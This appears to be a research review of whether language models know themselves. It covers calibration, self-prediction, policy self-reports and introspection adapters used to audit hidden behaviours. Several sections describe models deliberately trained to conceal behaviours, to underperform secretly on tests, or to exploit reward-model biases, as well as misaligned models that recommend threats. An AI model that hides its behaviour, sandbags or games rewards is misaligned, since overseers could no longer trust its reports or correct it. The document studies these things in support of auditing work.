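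| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% |

These averages combine properties of very different difficulty, since "odd or even" has only two possible answers and a letter has many more. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each score with a baseline, which is the score from always guessing the most common reply for that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" will be right 80% of the time. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. After training, GPT-4o beat it on some properties but not others.

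These models have to be fine-tuned to show self-knowledge, but Evans told Filan that he thinks the fine-tuning draws out an ability they already have. A model first learns to continue text written by others, and then to give replies that people rate as helpful. Neither kind of training does much to teach it to treat "you" in a question as referring to its own workings, so it may answer from what its training text contains about language models. A relatively small number of examples could then teach it what the question is about.

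Lin and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for GPT-3's stated confidence, with some direct evidence. A GPT-3 model with no confidence training already produced numerical representations of the questions and answers that partly separated right answers from wrong ones. Evans's argument about self-prediction rests mostly on the fine-tuning set being small compared with everything the model had seen before. That makes it plausible that the model already had the ability, but a few thousand examples can also teach a model something new.

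Evans also suggested that ordinary training might already include a little practice in introspection. If trainers reward a model for saying "I don't know" when it would otherwise make something up, the model needs some way to tell when it knows the answer. Filan objected that such training seems to make calibration worse. Evans replied that this was true of GPT-4's token probabilities but might not be true of the confidence a model expresses in words. If so, training for calibration could be one source of more general self-knowledge.

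### Testing the model against an outsider

The rise in accuracy after training is not yet evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself. The model was trained on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, and another model might have learned just as much from them. Testing this requires training another model on the same examples.

Kadavath and colleagues had tried a version of this test in 2022 to find out whether P(IK) reflected a model's own knowledge or only the difficulty of the question. They used two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A's initial training covered a high-quality collection of text four times, while Model B's covered it once, mixed with a larger and poorer collection from the web. After P(IK) training on its own record of right and wrong answers, each model was tested on trivia questions, including 650 that only A got right and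 826 that only B got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right, at 46.3% versus 40.8% for A and 47.7% versus 40.9% for B.

Kadavath and colleagues then also trained each model to predict which questions the other would get right. B predicted its own results slightly better than A predicted them, with AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.846. Both models predicted A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863.

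Cross-prediction, the central comparison in Binder and colleagues' study, has the same structure. Perez worked on both papers, so Binder and colleagues may well have borrowed the idea, but the similarity alone doesn't prove it. Evans compared the method to the study of introspection in people when he described it to Filan.

The new questions also suited the test much better than trivia. Kadavath and colleagues' two models mostly got the same questions right, so there was little difference between them for self-knowledge to explain. Two models continuing an arbitrary list of animals can differ much more.

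Binder and colleagues first trained Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict its own behaviour. This training slightly changed how Llama behaved, so they collected its outputs again and trained GPT-4o on those. GPT-4o therefore learned from exactly the behaviour it would have to predict, which if anything should have helped it. Both models had the same number and mix of training examples.

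On the held-out datasets, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. To rule out the possibility that GPT-4o was just worse at learning this kind of task, Binder and colleagues reversed the roles, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour less accurately than GPT-4o did. Self-prediction also beat cross-prediction when the predicted model was GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

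This is much stronger evidence than the P(IK) comparison, but it depends on an assumption. By Binder and colleagues' definition, the outsider should have all the training data of the model it is predicting. Nobody could give GPT-4o everything that Llama was trained on, so it had only examples of Llama's behaviour, which Binder and colleagues assume are roughly as good for this purpose. They also concede that it might be possible to work out a fact from the data even if one outsider fails to do so.

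### Calibration about behaviour

Binder and colleagues explicitly adapted a measure from calibration research to behaviour. The measure, mean absolute deviation, is expected calibration error with an equal number of answers in each bin. Lin and colleagues had used it to score GPT-3, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that their own error measure is the same under another name. Binder and colleagues replace confidence with the probability that a model gives to a property when it answers the hypothetical question, and accuracy with how often its real output has that property. If the second letter of a perfectly calibrated model's next animal is "e" in 60% of runs and "i" in 40%, the model would also give "e" a probability of 60% when it answers the hypothetical question.

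Before self-prediction training, Llama 70B's predictions about the second letter of the next animal it would name had an error of 23.0 percentage points relative to the real frequencies. Training reduced the error to 8.7 points, even though the training examples contained only Llama's output at temperature zero and so had no direct information about how often it would give each alternative. A different model trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3 points. These figures cover one model, one kind of prompt and one property, but in Binder and colleagues' calibration curves GPT-4o was also better calibrated about its own behaviour than another model was.

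### Predictions that follow a change in behaviour

A model might do well at self-prediction because it has stored a description of how it behaves. To test this, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour after its self-prediction training and checked whether its predictions changed too. They fine-tuned it on ordinary prompts paired with the outputs of a different language model, which also altered its behaviour on other kinds of prompt. They gave it no new hypothetical questions, so it had no examples of correct predictions about its new behaviour.

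After the model's behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Most predictions were still wrong, but if the model had been relying on a stored description, they should still have fitted the old behaviour. Binder and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of introspection, since another model trained on the same data probably wouldn't change in the same way on prompts it hadn't seen.

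### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself to work out the second letter of a word it hasn't written. On reading the hypothetical question about Laos, Peru and Fiji, the model would first process the quoted prompt much as it would a real one and form an internal representation of "Togo". Further internal steps would then extract the second letter, and the model would output "o".

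Self-simulation would explain the main results. Llama would predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o could because only Llama contains the machinery that produces Llama's outputs. If fine-tuning changed that machinery, the simulation would change too, without new examples. The simulation could also reflect how likely the alternatives were, which would explain the better calibration. But self-simulation is still a hypothesis, because Binder and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access and did not look inside them to see how it works.

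Filan doubted whether this should count as introspection. He said that if someone asks him what he'll choose for dinner tomorrow, he might recall that he usually eats Thai food, without examining himself. Evans agreed that people often predict themselves from memory, and that this isn't introspection in his sense because anyone else could use the same evidence. The strange questions in the study are meant to rule out predictions of this kind, since a model is unlikely to have read anything about how it continues a random string of digits. Evans also accepted that facts like these were far from the most interesting ones we would like a model to report.

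The answer deals with memory but not with the other half of Filan's objection. Even if a model has privileged access through self-simulation, this gives it only knowledge of an output. In the experiment with 100 imaginary people, a model could simulate which condo it would choose for Macbeth without being able to say how much weight it gave to ceiling height. A simpler way to find out a short output is to run the prompt. The 2025 conference version of Binder and colleagues' paper carefully limits "introspection" to privileged access to one's own behaviour. The original version defined it more broadly, as knowledge that comes from internal states and not from training data.

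### Where self-prediction failed

Models were bad at predicting properties of long outputs, such as stories. GPT-4o could not predict even the third word of its response better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Self-simulation would explain this. The second letter of a response is usually part of the first word, which the model is about to choose anyway. The third word depends on the two before it, so the model would have to work out all three internally before writing anything. For a story, it would have to do this for hundreds of words.

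Sycophancy was a more important failure, because it was one of Evans's own examples of what an honest model might disclose. On this test, self-prediction was 74.5% accurate, while cross-prediction by another model with the same examples was 76.5% accurate, so there is no sign that the first model was using information only it had. Without the comparison, 74.5% would look like good self-knowledge, and it is far higher than the 48.5% that Llama 70B averaged on the main test.

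Training in self-prediction also didn't make models consistently better at other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues tried tasks that require a model to know facts about itself and its situation, or to coordinate with copies of itself. Coordination should be easy for a model that can simulate itself, since its copies will do whatever it would do. The lack of a clear gain suggests that the models had learned to answer a particular kind of question, and didn't apply the skill to tasks that needed it but didn't ask for a prediction.

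Most models also failed to predict a property called "Knows What It Knows". Judging by its name, this is the property closest to P(IK), so the failure is some evidence against the idea that predicting correctness is just another form of self-prediction. It is only one property among many, though, and Kadavath and colleagues had shown that a model trained specifically to predict its own correctness can do it well on familiar kinds of question.

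It is also unclear what even successful predictions reveal about a model. In the comments on the forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one commenter concedes that a match between a model's predictions and its behaviour could be "just a form of consistency". A model that tends to favour money might choose the profitable option when asked for advice, and also say "yes" when asked whether it would do so, because the same tendency affects both answers. The commenter argues that the prediction is still informative because it reveals whether the model has a wealth-seeking policy.

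An experimenter can discover the model's policy by asking about hundreds of business decisions and counting the replies. The model itself has only predicted its choices one at a time. To state the policy, it would have to know what those choices have in common, and simulating any one of them wouldn't be enough.

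## Fine-tuned models that describe a policy they were never told about

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that fine-tuned models can sometimes state a policy they have learned, even though nobody has described it to them or trained them to describe themselves. The researchers called this behavioural self-awareness. Later studies have found clear signs of it in some models and almost none in others, depending partly on how the experimenter asks.

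### The original result

Researchers fine-tune a model on examples that show a behaviour without naming it, then ask the model about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to make risk-seeking decisions and asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" The model replied, "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained on programming tasks whose solutions had security flaws, could state, "The code I write is insecure".

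The prompts contained no examples of the behaviour, so the model couldn't have inferred the policy from its own earlier choices. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) therefore classifies the result as out-of-context reasoning, as when a model inferred from scattered distances that City 50337 was Paris.

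The design also deals with the worry that a model may only be describing how AI assistants usually behave, because a model fine-tuned to gamble would then give the wrong answer.

Lindsey goes further and says the result requires models to use privileged access to their own internals. But anyone who read the fine-tuning examples could also conclude that the model would prefer risk. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes reports of facts that follow from the training data, so a correct policy report is not enough to show privileged access.

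Models can describe their policies in more than a single word. Lindsey treats Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with 100 imaginary people as an extension of Betley and colleagues' work. The two OpenAI models in that experiment could report how much weight they gave each feature of a condo or a refrigerator without seeing any of their own choices, and training them to do so made their reports more accurate.

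### Self-ratings after misalignment and realignment

If a model's report of its policy depends on how it currently behaves, the report should change when the behaviour changes. In February 2026, Vaugrante and colleagues tested this by making models harmful and then partly reversing the change. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on wrong answers to trivia questions recommended threats as a way to gain respect in personal relationships. This is a harder test than the lottery question because the trivia answers contain no threats for the model to summarise.

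They used three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. They then fine-tuned the same copies on correct answers or secure code.

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They collected ten responses to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 rate them, and kept only the most harmful one. For the self-ratings, they averaged the results from four kinds of question. Three were direct: a choice between "harmless" and "harmful", a number from 0 to 10, and a rating of how well a statement described the model. For the fourth, which was indirect, they told the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, then asked about something else and checked the language of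 the reply.

Both measures in the table run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Model and training data | Harm, original | Harm, misaligned | Harm, realigned | Self-rating, original | Self-rating, misaligned | Self-rating, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Nano, trivia | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
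| Full, code | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Mini, code | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Nano, code | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

In the full-size model, self-ratings rise and fall with measured harm for both kinds of training data. This is the relevant comparison because the two scales aren't equivalent. A self-rating of 0.64 next to a measured harm of 0.80 doesn't mean that the model understated its harmfulness by 0.16.

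In the smaller models, self-ratings often don't track measured harm. After realignment on trivia, nano's self-rating fell from 0.63 to 0.17, but its measured harm fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. A developer who relied on the self-rating would have thought the model was mostly repaired. Mini showed the same pattern. But after realignment on code, mini's measured harm fell from 0.56 to 0.32 while its self-rating rose slightly.

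Across all 15 models (three originals, six misaligned and six realigned), the rank correlation between measured harm and self-rating was 0.79. Part of this comes from the originals, which are low on both measures, and without them the correlation is about 0.65. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-awareness tracks a model's actual alignment. Their evidence supports this for the full-size model, but the small trivia models' self-ratings seem to have followed the latest training data more closely than the models' behaviour.

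The trivia results also have a simpler possible explanation. These models had learned to give wrong answers, and the original models call themselves harmless, so a fine-tuned model might say "harmful" for the same reason that it gets a capital city wrong. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, a model trained on misaligned data may learn to call itself misaligned without examining anything.

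Models trained on insecure code are a better test, because their training didn't involve answering questions falsely. After misalignment, their self-ratings averaged 0.36, compared with 0.62 for the trivia models. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the code training caused less misalignment, and note that these models often replied with irrelevant material such as code. Less misalignment doesn't explain the result for mini, which was about as harmful after code training (0.56) as after trivia training (0.60) but rated itself 0.24 instead of 0.59. The study's best evidence is therefore the full-size code model's self-rating, which rose from 0.00 to 0.59 and then fell back to 0.08.

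The form of the question also affected the answers. The trivia models rated themselves worst when choosing between two words and most mildly when giving a number. Vaugrante and colleagues had first tried open questions, such as what the model would intend if it were free of all guidelines. Some replies were openly malign, but many were too ambiguous or random to classify, so they switched to fixed options. Their results therefore show that a model can place itself on a scale someone else has chosen, but not that it would have raised the subject itself.

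### Training models to report hidden behaviour

An auditor who suspects that a model takes risks can ask it about lotteries, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to ask more general questions, which models answer much less accurately. In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues call untrained self-awareness unreliable. They gave Qwen3 models a range of unusual behaviours and asked questions such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" Models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters all described the right behaviour less than 10% of the time.

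This is consistent with Betley and colleagues' result, since they asked about lotteries and so had already indicated which part of its behaviour the model should describe. But it limits the practical use of untrained reports, because the behaviours that most need reporting are the ones nobody has thought to ask about.

Shenoy and colleagues therefore trained models to describe their own behaviour. They built 682 fine-tuned models, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can be attached to a model without changing its existing weights. They attached the same adapter to many of these models in turn and adjusted it so that each model would describe its own behaviour in the first person. In a second stage, they trained it to produce accurate descriptions rather than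 plausible but wrong ones. The finished adapter can be attached to a new model fine-tuned from the same base.

With an adapter trained only through the first stage, the 14-billion-parameter model described 77.3% of the behaviours left out of the adapter's training, compared with 37.7% for the smallest model. The adapter was therefore more useful in larger models, although the models' unaided reports had not improved with size.

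The most demanding test was AuditBench, which has 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them. Another language model investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the investigator could use the adapter, and 53% of the time with the next best tool. The improvement is modest, and the score depends as much on the investigator as on the self-reports.

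Another test comes closer to asking for a policy. It used a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores a language model's responses during training. The model had 52 separate habits for doing this. It reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated the policy behind them, which was to get a high score. The adapter had been trained to report one behaviour per model, so this may be a limit of that training.

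The adapter also produced many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to two models that were secretly underperforming on tests, 33.0% of the responses mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance. So did 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that weren't deliberately underperforming. Adding models with harmless behaviours to the training set reduced correct reports on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter became more likely to report harmless behaviours. The reports therefore depend on the adapter's training as well as the model's behaviour.

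Shenoy and colleagues believe that the adapter mostly draws out information the models already have, partly because much smaller adapters also work. They don't claim that it produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (July 2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter can work very well on one behaviour and fail completely on a similar one. They tested it on eight versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. One version inserted French phrases into English replies when the prompt contained some French. Another replied entirely in French when it saw a particular code word. They asked each version 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies described the behaviour. The adapter succeeded on every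 question for the phrase-inserting version and on none for the code-word version. At least 99% of the code-word version's replies confidently described a behaviour it didn't have.

Their alternative trains a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data but no description of the behaviour. They first record the model's internal activations on prompts from the fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and use the average difference between the two to represent the behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep this representation active while the model answers general questions about itself. This alone can make the model perform the behaviour, for example by answering in French, so they also train the adapter to keep the model's replies in coherent English.

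The eight versions had an average success rate of 66%, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. False descriptions of behaviour fell from 59% of all replies to 29%. These success rates are generous, since one correct reply in five counts as a success, and an auditor would still have to work out which replies to believe.

Because the method uses the fine-tuning data, its reports might describe the data instead of the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked this by saving the model that switches to French at five points during its fine-tuning. For each saved version, they trained a new adapter and measured how much more French the model used with the code word than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the difference was 0.26 or less, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once it reached 0.70, more than half did. The training data were the same throughout, so the reports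 depended on what the model had learned from them. This is good evidence, though it covers only one behaviour.

Some self-reports also described behaviour beyond the training examples. One version had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and under certain instructions it also answered other questions falsely. With the new adapter, it described a tendency "to say things that are not true". A language model judge classed 420 of its 500 replies as correct descriptions of this general tendency. Human raters were much stricter. Across the three versions with such general tendencies, they agreed with only about 30% of these classifications.

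Without an adapter, none of those three versions gave a correct report, whereas GPT-4.1 rated itself harmful after similar training on false trivia. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Kutsyk and Zieliński used a different model and open questions, and the general tendencies in their models appeared only under particular conditions. They cite work by Wang and colleagues showing that self-awareness is severely limited when a behaviour depends on a narrow trigger. Self-reports would be most valuable for triggered behaviour, because ordinary testing can easily miss it.

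### What came from calibration research and what was new

Owain Evans, the last author on Betley and colleagues' paper, also co-wrote the calibration and self-prediction papers. James Chua co-wrote both Betley and colleagues' paper and Binder and colleagues' study.

Above all, the later studies resemble calibration research in checking a model's self-description against a separate measurement. Kadavath and colleagues compared P(IK) with the share of sampled answers that were correct, and Vaugrante and colleagues compared self-ratings with the harmfulness of sampled responses. Without the second measurement, nano's low self-rating after realignment would have looked like evidence that realignment had worked.

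Shenoy and colleagues were less strict about this. Their training labels described the behaviour they had tried to give each model, but some models with rare behaviours never displayed them in testing. Leaving those models out made no clear difference to the results. These labels are still a less reliable standard than a measured success rate, because a model that never learned its intended behaviour would be marked wrong for correctly saying it had no unusual habit.

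The later studies also tested on unfamiliar material, as Lin and colleagues had with GPT-3. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on models whose behaviours and training methods differed from those used in its training. According to Lindsey, GPT-3 stayed moderately well calibrated on new kinds of question, but an adapter's success rate could fall sharply. An adapter for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on seven categories of behaviour, gave correct reports 64.4% of the time on new behaviours from those categories, but on AuditBench the rate stopped improving at about 10%.

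Betley and colleagues departed from earlier work mainly by not training models to report on themselves. Lin and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues, and Binder and colleagues had all used such training, although Kadavath and colleagues also obtained P(True) from models without fine-tuning them for it. The adapters of 2026 reintroduced training because untrained reports weren't reliable enough for auditing.

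A policy report such as "I prefer risky options" also covers a general tendency, whereas a statement of confidence such as "I am 80% sure that it was Jefferson" usually concerns one answer. The policy report implies something about every lottery the model might see, including kinds that weren't in its training data. Lin and colleagues' work lies between the two. Their training labels gave GPT-3's accuracy on a whole group of problems, so the number the model learned to give partly described how it did on problems of that kind.

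The third change is that the truth of a policy report depends on the model's own behaviour, not on outside facts as an answer's does. A report of risk-seeking is true if the model gambles often enough, whether or not gambling is wise.

This contrast is clearest for tastes such as risk. It is less clear for insecure code, because "The code I write is insecure" is true only if the code has security flaws, which depends on facts about computers. It is weaker still for the model that learned to give false trivia answers. When that model says it tends to say untrue things, it is both reporting a policy and predicting that its answers will be wrong. If it named Paris as the capital of Latvia, a researcher could ask how confident it was and check whether the number agreed with its self-description. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked only general questions about its behaviour, so they couldn't make this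 comparison.

The adapters' reports also lack the probabilities used in calibration research, so researchers can't score them for calibration and users can't ignore those below some threshold. A false report sounds as certain as a true one. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that calibration, or letting the adapter decline to answer, could reduce false reports. If a model could attach a reliable probability to each description of its own behaviour, an auditor would know which ones to investigate first.

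### How papers from 2026 classify the two lines of research

Several of these papers relate calibration to policy reports, in different ways. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and Lindsey's paper are mainly about whether a model can notice a concept that researchers have added to its internal activations, and they discuss other kinds of self-report as related work.

| Paper | Calibration | Self-prediction | Policy reports |
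|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Self-knowledge | Self-knowledge | Self-knowledge |
| Lindsey | Metaknowledge, a case of self-modelling | Self-modelling | Awareness of propensities |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Not discussed | Trait introspection | Trait introspection |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | Self-awareness or introspection | Self-awareness or introspection | Self-awareness or introspection |

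*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* lists Kadavath and colleagues, Binder and colleagues, and Betley and colleagues as behavioural evidence that models have self-knowledge, and describes Betley and colleagues' study as an extension of Binder and colleagues'. This grouping is reasonable if self-knowledge means any true information a model has about itself, but that definition is broad enough to include a model's knowledge of its own name.

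Lindsey's classification depends more on how the reports might come about. Metaknowledge is a model's knowledge of what it knows. Lindsey cites a case study in which a model seemed to use one mechanism to judge whether it knew of something and another to retrieve facts about it. A model could therefore answer questions about its knowledge without examining the process that produces its answers. Lindsey thinks a more introspective mechanism is at least partly responsible for policy reports. The separate headings thus reflect a hypothesis about how models work, based on only a few experiments.

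Shenoy and colleagues distinguish reports about a model's lasting traits from reports about its current internal state. Calibration doesn't clearly fit either category, because confidence in a particular answer seems to be a current state, while being bad at long multiplication is a lasting trait.

Taking the studies together, Vaugrante and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion, that models maintain internal representations of both their behaviour and their knowledge. Even if they are right, a model could use entirely separate processes to report the two kinds of representation. The headings under which researchers group results reflect the resemblances they see and the differences they think matter, but are not evidence about whether the abilities are the same.

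Measuring both abilities in the same models would provide better evidence. It could show whether models that describe their policies well are also well calibrated, or whether training one ability improves the other. None of the four papers in the table does this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines in detail how a model detects an added concept, but concludes that it is unclear whether other kinds of introspection use the same mechanisms.

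## Three views on whether these are one ability or two

Suppose a model correctly puts its chance of answering a trivia question at 70%, and also correctly says that it likes to gamble. It might use one ability for both statements, or a different ability for each. A third possibility is that any capable observer could draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, in which case neither statement shows special self-knowledge. Each view has some support in the literature, but researchers have mostly discussed the issue in passing, so parts of the case for each are reconstructions.

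### One ability: correctness as a property of the output

The case for one ability starts from Binder and colleagues' view that calibration research is a variant of self-prediction. The argument below is a reconstruction that extends their view to policy reports, using notation from *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

In this notation, π(a | s) is the probability that the model produces output a after prompt s. Naphade and colleagues call π the model's policy. It covers everything the model might do, whereas a learned policy such as risk-seeking is one broad regularity within it. Let g(s, a) be 1 if the output has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of that property on one prompt, adding up all possible outputs, is

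R(s) = Σ π(a | s) × g(s, a)

If the question is whether the model's next number will be even, g is 1 for even numbers. For P(IK), g is 1 for right answers. A policy report needs one more step, which is to average over a set of prompts D:

R(D) = average of R(s) over the prompts in D

If D is a set of 100 lotteries and g is 1 for the risky option, R(D) is how often the model chooses that option. P(IK) and the policy report therefore differ in both the property they describe and the number of prompts they cover. The other two combinations of property and number of prompts also exist.

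| Property | One prompt | Many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | "I will probably get this right" | "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" |
| Anything else | "My next number would be even" | "I prefer risky options" |

The statement about multiplication is as general as the one about risk, but it concerns correctness. Binder and colleagues similarly suggest that an honest model could say whether it knows the news from the last 90 days. If all four statements are estimates of the same kind of quantity, nothing in the table obviously requires a second ability.

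In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Perez and Long come close to relying on this view. They propose training models on many kinds of questions about themselves, in the hope that the skill will carry over to questions nobody can check, such as whether a model has desires. As a precedent, they cite the finding that models can learn to state how likely they are to answer correctly. Their plan makes most sense if different kinds of self-report have something in common, though they aren't confident it would make self-reports reliable enough to be useful. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), also lists behavioural self-awareness among the capabilities that derive from metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking.

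One objection is that a shared formula proves very little. People forecast both temperatures and share prices, but a good meteorologist may be bad at predicting share prices. Comşa and Shanahan have a related worry about Perez and Long's plan. Even if the training worked, researchers might have evidence of a "mysterious" faculty without knowing how the model's internal states produced its reports.

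Self-simulation is a partial reply, because several of these reports could share that mechanism. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether it knows something might internally form a set of possible answers, find that one has a probability of 80%, and report "I'm 80% confident". The model could use the same process to predict whether its next number would be even. Self-simulation explains "I prefer risky options" less convincingly, since the model would have to simulate many lotteries before writing anything.

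### Two abilities: truth and tendency

The best argument against the one-ability view is in a footnote to Binder and colleagues' own paper. They point out that correctness, unlike the properties in their experiments, depends on a truth that the model can't access directly.

In the notation above, a model that doesn't know the right answer can only put its own estimate in place of g, and that estimate is P(True):

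forecast of P(IK) = Σ π(a | s) × P(True) for answer a

This formula is a reconstruction, but it follows from the footnote. The first factor is knowledge about the model and the second is knowledge about the world. Suppose a model always names Monroe as the third president and predicts perfectly that it will, but gives Monroe a P(True) of 90%. It then forecasts a 90% chance of being right, even though it is always wrong.

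A defender of the one-ability view can answer that a model may not need the second factor. If it usually gives the same answer when it is right and varied answers when it is guessing, its consistency is a reasonable guide to its correctness. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) compared the two directly in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, then tested them on other topics. They scored consistency from 0, if a model picks every option equally often, to 1, if it always picks the same option.

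On medical questions, one 9-billion-parameter model's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was badly overconfident on questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test topics were closer to the training topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

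Both sides can cite this result. Consistency depends only on the model's output, so the ability that carried over to unfamiliar topics looks like self-prediction, as the one-ability view would suggest. But the ability to tell a confident right answer from a confident wrong one did not carry over, and that is much of what people want from calibration.

The two reports may also draw on different sources. A model could report a taste for risk by out-of-context reasoning from its fine-tuning examples. It is much harder to work out from a model's training data whether it will get a particular question right. Binder and colleagues note that even someone with all of a leading model's training data might find it impractical to predict what the model knows in every domain.

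The standard examples do differ in this way, but the difference doesn't hold for every statement of each kind. A model could infer from negative feedback that it is bad at multiplication, and someone reading the wrong trivia answers that led GPT-4.1 to recommend threats would have struggled to predict that behaviour.

Two other contrasts are weaker arguments for separate abilities. One is that policy reports are general and statements of confidence usually aren't, but the statement about multiplication is both general and about correctness. The other is that researchers usually train models to give calibrated confidence, while Betley and colleagues didn't train theirs to report policies. That difference mostly reflects how researchers ran the experiments, and Shenoy and colleagues did train models to report policies.

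*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) concludes from experiments that there are two abilities, though its conclusion does not cover policy reports. Ackerman had models play two games instead of asking them for self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can sense its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong. In the Second Chance Game, the experimenter tells a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to anticipate what it would normally say and avoid it.

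Many models showed modest skill at delegating. After Ackerman controlled for surface signs of difficulty, such as the length of the question, the correlation between a model's earlier results and its decisions never exceeded 0.3. Fewer models succeeded in the Second Chance Game, and their success was also modest. Some seemed to succeed by other means, but none of the alternative explanations he tested could explain the results of OpenAI's GPT models. He concludes that anticipating one's output is a separate skill from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one.

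However, the games may simply differ in difficulty. The Second Chance Game requires a model to anticipate its answer and then override it, so a model with one weak ability might pass the Delegate Game but fail the Second Chance Game. Ackerman also found that some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, which would hide any ability they had to judge their own confidence. Both games concern one question at a time, so neither tests whether a model can describe its general tendencies.

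### Judging the content or knowing the generator

Naphade and colleagues, by contrast, argue that calibration studies often confuse real metacognition with evaluating content, which takes knowledge of the world. They want to measure knowledge of the generator, meaning the model that produces the text. P(True) is a judgement of content, whereas a model has to know something about its own behaviour to predict which name it would give.

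They call a model f-introspective if it can accurately compute f(π, s), some function of its own policy and a prompt, without writing out any reasoning. They call this policy introspection, and reserve "mechanistic introspection" for functions that also depend on the model's parameters or internal activations. Because f can be any function, including the rate of correct answers, P(IK) qualifies as policy introspection under their definition, even though they criticise calibration research for measuring something else. The two positions are compatible if their complaint is that a model can get P(IK) right without computing it from π, for example by recognising that a question is hard.

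In an appendix, they divide mechanistic introspection into knowledge of one's current activations, which they compare to a person's "feeling of knowing", and knowledge of one's weights, which they compare to a person's awareness of being bad at names. This division fits the two-ability view better. Confidence in an answer seems to belong with the first kind and a policy report with the second, but they tested neither.

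Introspect-Bench covers only policy introspection. It has 796 items in four tasks, chosen because the prompts have no standard answer and different models respond to them differently.

- *Word prediction:* the model predicts a particular word of the response it would give to a prompt.
- *Ethical dilemmas:* the model predicts, without reasoning, how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step. Naphade and colleagues compare this with its average over ten reasoned attempts. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed enough.
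- *Prompt recognition:* the model sees a response it wrote and picks out, from several paraphrases, the question that produced it.
- *Heads-Up:* the model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

The published scores cover ten models. A separate row, labelled "Self Introspection", seems to be the average for models working on their own output. The last column below is a simple average of the ten models' scores.

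| Task | "Self Introspection" | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Ethical dilemmas | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Prompt recognition | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Heads-Up | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Naphade and colleagues report that models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), and take this as evidence of privileged access. Their table appears to show that the advantage came from the two tasks in which a model predicts its own output in advance. In the two tasks that involve working backwards from a text, models seem to have done slightly worse with their own texts than with other models' texts.

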